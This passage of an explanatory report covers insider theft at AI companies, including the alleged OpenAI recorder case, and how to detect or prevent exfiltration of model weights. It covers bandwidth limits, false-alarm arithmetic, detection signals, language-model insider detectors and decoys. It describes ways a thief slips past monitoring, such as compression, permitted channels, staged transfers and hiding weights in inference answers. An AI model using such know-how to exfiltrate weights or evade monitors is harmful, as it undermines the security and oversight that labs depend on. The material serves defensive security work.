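The filing relies heavily on logs from two software tools. One was a "productivity tool" that Alfozan allegedly asked about office buildings, meeting rooms and their capacities, calendars, and the places where company leaders met. It was presumably an internal tool, since it could answer such questions about OpenAI. The other was an AI chatbot, unnamed in the filing, with activity logged under an account associated with his wife.

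Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* dates the chatbot questions to 24–30 September. They covered recording sound continuously, connecting a device to Wi-Fi, encrypting its storage and concealing the hardware. Some mentioned the MAC address (a number that identifies a device on a network) of the recorder OpenAI found, which ties the account to the device much more firmly than general questions about microphones would. But the account wasn't in Alfozan's name, so this doesn't by itself prove who typed the questions, and the defence may well say so.

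Questions to an AI tool are better evidence of a person's purpose than anything in a kernel log. A person who asks how to hide a recorder, for example, has described a plan. The questions to the internal tool were far more ordinary. They asked which rooms were free and how many people fit in them, as anyone organising a meeting would, and became suspicious only after the sweep. An alert on such questions would also have flagged every request for a large room to the security team.

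OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and where it came from. Neither the company nor the reports explain how much the models contributed beyond what a search of the logs would have found.

#### Did he take anything else?

*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "at this time" it has "no indications" that the arrested employee improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI's investigation was still open when OpenAI said this. How much the statement shows depends on what the company's records cover, and in August OpenAI was still improving its security logging.

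The statement should be fairly easy to check for weights. Access to them needs approval, so investigators can list every permission Alfozan requested in his 15 months there and compare each with what his account then read. If he had held standing access, they would have had to judge every read on its own. The statement is harder to check for code and chat, which are open to many employees.

It's also unclear whether the recorder captured any conversation. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, while Tom's Guide reports that security staff couldn't read the encrypted contents. Recording terminals and limiting access to weights would not have stopped someone from listening to a meeting. A door lock that opens only for people with a current booking would have kept him out or recorded his entry.

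### Records that raised the alarm and records that built the case

| | ByteDance | Google | OpenAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the person held | Intern who worked on model training | Authorized to read data-centre documents | Employee, without authority to enter the room |
| What was done | Tampered with code (company); stopped another intern's program (Tian) | Copied confidential documents | Hid an audio recorder |
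| What raised the alarm | Not disclosed | Detection of a late upload, then news of his startup | Physical search of the room |
| Time from the act to its discovery | At most three months | 19 months from the first upload | Two days |
| Records used afterwards | Not disclosed | Network history, badge scans, entrance camera | Questions to software tools, cameras |

At Google and OpenAI, records were much more useful for reconstructing events than for detecting them, mostly because an investigator who already has a name, a date or a device can search for it even in crude logs. Detection software must pick out the harmful event from everything that thousands of employees do, and the harmful events here were document uploads and questions about meeting rooms, which look like ordinary work.

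Google's detection of the December upload is the exception. It came within six days but did not trigger a search of Ding's earlier transfers. Google already had the logs that it searched three weeks later, and if it had searched them on 8 December, it would have found the main series of transfers before Ding booked his flight or resigned.

A company can make it a rule to search a person's entire transfer history after finding one unauthorized transfer, before closing the matter. This requires no new recording, only logs that go back far enough and an investigator with permission to read them. Most searches will find nothing, and they are intrusive for an employee who made an honest mistake, so the company should tell staff about the rule in advance. The rule would also apply to a researcher whose weights turned up on an unapproved server. Her explanation for that copy might be true, but the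 logs would show whether there had been others.

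## Telling routine copying of weights from theft

Theft is harder to find when a company has no suspect, because it has to check all the copies its researchers make, most of them for evaluations, instead of one person's past copies. Weights are easier to watch for than the documents Linwei Ding took from Google, because they are large and take time to move.

### What a bandwidth limit buys

The table shows how long a copy takes at three connection speeds. The 500 GB column is for the model in the running example, stored at 4 bits per weight.

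| Speed | 2 TB model | Same model, 500 GB | Model with 30 billion parameters, 60 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 80 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 5.6 days |

At 10 Gbit/s, the 2 TB copy could finish before anyone looks into the first alert. At 100 Mbit/s the security team has almost two days, and at 1 Mbit/s half a year. Anthropic's bandwidth limits rely on this effect.

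Limiting transfer speed makes a theft take longer, which helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this with a fixed probability *p* that the company detects the transfer on any given day. A thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2%, the thief succeeds 96% of the time at 100 Mbit/s and 2.4% of the time at 1 Mbit/s. If nobody monitors the traffic, *p* is zero and the thief succeeds at any speed.

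The formula assumes that each day brings a fresh chance of detection. But staff who have seen a small, steady flow for a month may regard it as normal, so a very long transfer is probably less likely to be detected than the formula suggests.

Three things weaken a limit:

- **Compression.** With *p* at 2% and a speed of 1 Mbit/s, a thief who needs only the 500 GB version succeeds 39% of the time instead of 2.4%. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.
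- **Smaller models.** A limit that protects the largest model for half a year protects a 60 GB model for less than a week.
- **Permitted channels.** Approved routes to other data centres are exceptions to the limit. Answers to customers also leave the protected environment all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who controls a server and hides weights in its answers. It proposes checking the answers in a way that limits how much data they can hide.

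A cap on total data is stricter than a limit on speed. A connection that runs at 1 Mbit/s all year carries 3.9 TB, almost two copies of the 2 TB model. But if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

Strict caps also hurt customers, who need the model's answers. The same paper proposes compressing outgoing text, which is much easier to compress than weights, so that a company can set a lower cap. For the most capable models, it suggests that the model send only a few bits, as answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which would then write the full text.

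### The arithmetic of false alarms

Within the company's own network, copies run at full speed and a detector has to classify each one. Suppose 500 researchers each make 20 bulk copies per working day, where a bulk copy is any job or command that reads a complete set of weights. Over 250 working days, that is 2.5 million copies a year. Suppose also that one of them is a theft, and that the detector catches a theft with 90% probability and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate copies.

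The detector then raises about 2,500 false alarms a year. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that any one alarm is the theft:

```
P(theft | alarm) = (0.0000004 × 0.9) / (0.0000004 × 0.9 + 0.001)
                 ≈ 0.00036
```

If one copy in 2.5 million is a theft, about one alarm in 2,800 would be real. Even if the detector never missed a theft, only one alarm in 2,500 would be real, because the result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

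Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that security monitoring is subject to the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to ignore how rare an event is when judging a test for it. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

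Ten false alarms a working day, as in the example with 500 researchers, is few enough to review. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to catch insider threats, designed for up to ten audits a day. But a reviewer could clear ten alarms every day for a year and find at most one real theft. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to this, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

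#### Judging fewer copies

The company can do better by running the detector only on copies that leave the protected environment. If those are 0.5% of all copies, the detector checks 12,500 copies a year and raises about 12 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real rises to about 7%, and a reviewer would have time to spend half a day on each alarm.

This works only if a theft has to cross the border that the company monitors. An insider could make an ordinary copy inside the environment and take the data out later by a route that nobody counts as a copy, such as a drive or a model's answers. The assumed rate of one theft a year is also a guess, and probably too high. At one theft in ten years, the 7% falls to 0.7%.

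### Six signals

The company needs signals that distinguish theft from routine work among the 12,500 copies. The storage logs record the file, account and time of each copy, and the kernel and network records provide the remaining signals.

Software checks the destination of each copy against the company's register of machines, as with the alerts in the EU code. This catches a copy sent to an outside server but misses one sent to an approved machine from which someone later takes the data. It also wrongly flags copies to a new cluster that nobody has registered yet, and it can't distinguish the company's storage from a private account with the same cloud provider.

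The **requesting identity** is the account that asks for the copy and the device its owner logged in from. A request from a sales account or an unknown laptop is worth checking. This signal wrongly flags people who have just changed teams or replaced a laptop, and it misses insiders who work on the model and intruders who work through a researcher's own computer.

A copy with no linked job or ticket has no stated purpose, which makes it a possible sign of theft. An intruder who doesn't know the company's procedures will probably omit the link, but so will honest staff in a hurry. If staff forget it for 5% of the 12,500 outgoing copies each year, the company gets 625 false alarms, so the copying tool should refuse to run without a linked job or ticket. This check also misses a second copy made under a valid ticket, unless each ticket covers only one copy.

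A first-occurrence check flags an account that reads a model, or sends data to a destination, for the first time. An intruder exploring a stolen account triggers it quickly, but so do new employees and everyone who reads a newly released checkpoint. Facade reduces this problem by discarding an unusual event if several people in similar jobs did something similar. For weights, that filter could also hide a theft on the day of a release. A patient insider can also avoid being flagged by first making the unusual copy routine, which Axelsson lists among the known weaknesses of systems that learn what is normal.

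One signal compares how much an engineer copies with her own past volume. It catches someone who normally copies one model a week and then copies ten in an evening. It also wrongly flags engineers who copy more than usual before a benchmark deadline or during a move to a new cluster. It misses a single stolen copy by someone who makes 20 a day, since the theft raises her total by only 5%. Kantchelian and colleagues consider volume unsuitable for detecting insiders because a thief may need only one document. Model weights are an exception, at least at the border, because few legitimate transfers there are as large.

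**Change of file format.** A program that reads a whole model and writes a file of similar or smaller size, under another name or as an archive, may be preparing the model for removal. Researchers also do this when they convert checkpoints, so on its own this is probably the weakest of the six signals. It is more useful as a reason to check where the new file goes.

The table applies the signals to four copies. In the third, the researcher uses her valid permission to make an unauthorized second copy on an approved machine and plans to take the weights home from there.

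| Signal | Her approved copy to `eval2` | Intruder in her account, outside address | Her second copy, approved machine | New colleague's first evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Requesting identity | No alarm | Alarm if the device is new | No alarm | No alarm |
| Linked job or ticket | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm if a ticket covers only one copy | No alarm |
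| First occurrence | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Volume against own past | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm, since there is no past |
| Change of format | No alarm | Alarm if the intruder converts the files | Alarm if she converts the files | No alarm |

The intruder triggers at least three signals, the honest new colleague triggers two, and the dishonest researcher triggers at most one unless she converts the files. A company that requires two signals before it raises an alarm would therefore investigate the new colleague and miss the researcher. If each signal were wrong 1% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 copies. Requiring two signals reduces false alarms by less than that, because a person who is new to a project triggers several signals at once.

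### What tests of detectors have found

Companies rarely publish records of real insiders, so most researchers test their detectors on simulated data. The most common source is CERT, a family of data sets from Carnegie Mellon University that imitates a company's logins, emails, file accesses and web visits. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release r4.2 covers 32.8 million activities by 1,000 invented employees, including 7,316 harmful activities by 70 insiders. These insiders make up 7% of the staff, and none of them copies model weights.

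#### Language models on simulated companies

Detectors built on language models score well on CERT. In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave log entries to several models and combined their votes, giving more weight to models that had done well on such tasks. On CERT r4.2, the system detected 98.7% of harmful entries and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless ones.

At that rate, the 2.5 million copies in the example would produce 55,000 false alarms a year. Li and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the alarms were correct, but that figure depends on how common harmful entries were in the test. Like earlier studies, they had cut the harmless cases to fewer than 20,000, and their figures imply that about a quarter of the test entries were harmful. The choice of model also mattered, since Llama 3.3 70B wrongly flagged 64.4% of the harmless entries when given the same instructions.

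*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports false alarms per day, which is easier to judge. On CERT r4.2, its method reduced them from 79.72 to 6.32 a day, or about 2,300 a year for a company of 1,000 people. A simpler baseline produced only 0.42 a day but caught almost nobody. The paper wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company with 51 days of records. Fixed program code decides what happens, and language models write only the text. Flynt tested ten language models on finding insiders in these records. Their final verdicts scored nearly the same, with eight of the ten tied. But in a period before any insider had become active, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39.

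Two of Flynt's scenarios resemble weight theft:

- **A stolen account.** An insider called Jax phones his colleague Chris and tricks him, and 17 minutes later someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris, whose own phone and office sessions had continued normally that day. The other eight listed him as a suspect. This is one invented case, so the ratio of eight to two means little, but a company that acted on such a verdict would suspend the victim.
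- **Theft in stages.** Jax copies files to his computer, compresses them into an archive and moves the archive to a cloud folder, each on a different day. Software that looks for two suspicious signs within one week can miss this if the stages fall in different weeks. All ten models reconstructed the whole trail, but the last record contained a field with the date of the first stage. A real log would have no such field.

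#### Who the person is, and what they did

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines what a detector's score measures. The detector was a language model trained on text descriptions of honest employees' days in the CERT dataset. The worse it predicted the text for a new day, the more suspicious it rated that day. The text included the employee's department and personality scores as well as their activity.

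Angdembay measured how often a harmful day scored higher than an innocent day of the same person. This happened 68% of the time when the score used the full text and 85% when it counted only the activity. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the original score had therefore measured how unusual the employee was. The standard test doesn't reveal this because it compares days across the whole company, and in this data 99.5% of those comparisons are between two different people.

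A company should compare a researcher's copying mainly with her own past copying. Otherwise it may keep investigating someone just because her project is unusual. New employees have no copying history, so the company has to rely on the copy's destination and the ticket.

Angdembay also tested the explanations that come with such alarms, which point to patterns inside the model. Removing the patterns that supposedly indicated an insider made the model's predictions worse, but no more so on harmful days than on innocent ones. A reviewer shouldn't treat such an explanation as evidence against anyone.

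#### Why simulated data limit the results

In *Chimera* (2025), Yu, Ma and colleagues asked five security experts to rate the realism of log samples from 1 to 5. The CERT dataset scored 1.78, and data from real students in a competition scored 4.25. Yu and colleagues' own data scored 4.20. They generated it by having language models play the 20 employees of a company for a month, in three versions, with 15 kinds of attack.

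Yu and colleagues then ran four existing detectors on both kinds of data. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detectors scored 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT and 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. Three of the four flagged everything when trained on CERT and tested on the new data. The new data are also simulated, so scores could drop again at a real company.

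Some tests are circular as well. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), language models wrote the log entries, 1% of which showed insider activity, and language models then tried to find that 1%. Such a test may mainly show that models can recognise insider activity as models portray it, rather than as it appears in real logs.

#### Detectors in real use

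Two companies report results from detectors in daily use. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 of the product's alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Most false alarms came from ambiguous data, unclear feedback, or ordinary administrative work that resembled an attack. These figures come from the vendor, cover attacks in general, and don't show how many attacks the detector missed. Li and colleagues report that their system cut manual review of log samples at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu by about 90%, but they don't report how many incidents it missed.

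Google's Facade offers the strongest evidence, because Kantchelian and colleagues tested it on simulated attacks hidden among Google employees' real activity. The system represents each employee by role, team and meetings, and each document or database by who has opened it before. It treats an access as more suspicious the further apart these two representations are. For single events, the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.0003%, which would mean about eight false alarms a year on 2.5 million copies. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping false alarms this low means missing more attacks.

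The result may not apply to weights. Facade relies on dishonest employees behaving differently from honest colleagues in the same role. A researcher who steals the model she evaluates every day opens the files someone in her role would be expected to open. Facade was in use while Ding was copying documents, but Google hasn't said whether the system examined his accesses.

### Microsoft's exposure of 38 TB

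Employees can also leak data while sharing files in good faith, and judging their intentions correctly doesn't prevent this. Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the whole storage account instead of only the folder with the models. The account also held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

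The researchers put the link online in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. A day after it expired, they extended it to 2051. The security company Wiz found it in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The Record quotes Microsoft as saying that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

None of the six signals would have helped much, because the employees had the right to share the models, had a real purpose for doing so, and intended strangers to download them. The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files, so an attacker could have replaced the models with ones that ran malicious code on other researchers' machines.

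There was no record that would have exposed the mistake. Azure creates this type of link in the user's browser, so an administrator can't list the links or see who made them. Their use is logged only if someone has turned on logging for that storage account. To cancel one link, an administrator has to replace the account's key, which breaks every other link made with that key.

Wiz recommends keeping anything that outsiders may download in a separate storage account, and using a type of link that expires after at most seven days and is tied to a named user. The separate account helps more, because a mistake in the link then exposes only files that were meant to be public. A company that releases some models openly and keeps others secret should never store both in the same account.

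### Removing the ambiguity

A separate account for sharing prevents a mistake without anyone having to detect it, and the same approach works for copies of weights. If people had no direct access to the files, as at RAND's SL3, any direct copy would be a violation. The designs below follow from the earlier arguments, but no company seems to have published results for any of them.

#### Copies on request

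In the first design, only a service account can copy weights between places, and only between places on a register. The researcher asks for a copy, and the service makes it. For the copy in the running example, the service's log might contain this:

```
{"request": "cp-20931", "requested_by": "lin", "ticket": "EVAL-418",
 "model": "m1", "from": "train1", "to": "eval2",
 "copied_by": "svc-weights", "bytes": 2000000000000,
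 "started": "2026-10-07T15:02:11Z", "finished": "2026-10-07T15:35:31Z",
 "delete_after": "2026-10-14"}
```

This record lists the person, purpose, destination and size, which reviewers would otherwise have to assemble from several logs. The service looks up `eval2` in the register, so the researcher can't redirect the copy by changing a setting in her own directory. The deletion date keeps forgotten copies from piling up.

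Jobs are harder to handle because a researcher's own code runs next to the weights and can read them. The company can still let these jobs run if their machines have no outgoing route that can carry bulk data. The copying service is then the only fast way out, so any other large flow at the border can trigger an alarm without statistical analysis.

Some people will still need the files themselves, for example to repair a damaged checkpoint. If that happens for 0.1% of the 2.5 million copies, approvers will get ten requests per working day, which will take half an hour at three minutes each.

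Like an evaluation service, the copying service has standing access to every model, so changes to its code need equally strict review. Someone can also lie about why they want a model copied to a registered location, so this design also requires control over who can log in at the destination.

#### Encrypted weights

In the second design, the company stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to machines on the register. If the researcher copies the files to a server at home, she gets 2 TB of unreadable data. Reviewers can then largely ignore copies and watch key requests, which come from machines and are far fewer than copies if each machine keeps its key between jobs.

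Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit but not in use. To run a model, a machine has to decrypt the weights into its memory, and someone with root on that machine could read them. A researcher's own code could also write out a decrypted copy, so jobs still need restricted outgoing connections.

#### Decoy weights

No job or person needs to open a decoy, such as the fake copy of the weights that RAND suggests, so a read of one is suspicious. Backup programs and text searches from an editor would also open decoys, so the operator has to exempt the backup programs and expect an occasional false alarm from the searches.

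*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models decoys mathematically, though for industrial systems such as power grids. In the model, each employee is either honest or malicious, and both kinds come across decoys at random but at different rates. The company chooses how many decoys to place, how long to watch, and whether to act after the first, second or third contact. More decoys and longer monitoring catch more thieves but also lead to more accusations against honest people.

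The simplest version, in which one contact raises the alarm, can be worked by hand. If a person opens any given decoy λ times a year on average, the probability that they open at least one of *n* decoys within a year is 1 − e^(−*n*λ). Suppose that an honest researcher opens a given decoy once in 100 years and a thief once in two years:

| | 1 decoy | 10 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Thief caught within a year | 39% | 99% |
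| Honest researchers flagged, out of 500 | 5 | 48 |

These rates are invented, and Mehrani and colleagues' rates are assumptions too. For a researcher who knows where the real weights are, λ is close to zero, and even 100 decoys won't catch her.

Waiting for a second or third contact with a decoy spares honest people from false accusations, but Mehrani and colleagues find that this advantage can disappear once the company adds enough decoys to catch the same share of thieves. In their model, acting on the first contact is better when a theft would do far more harm than a false accusation, as the theft of frontier weights would. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the company responds, and a short phone call to the account's owner does little harm. The company should call rather than send a message because an intruder may be reading the owner's messages.
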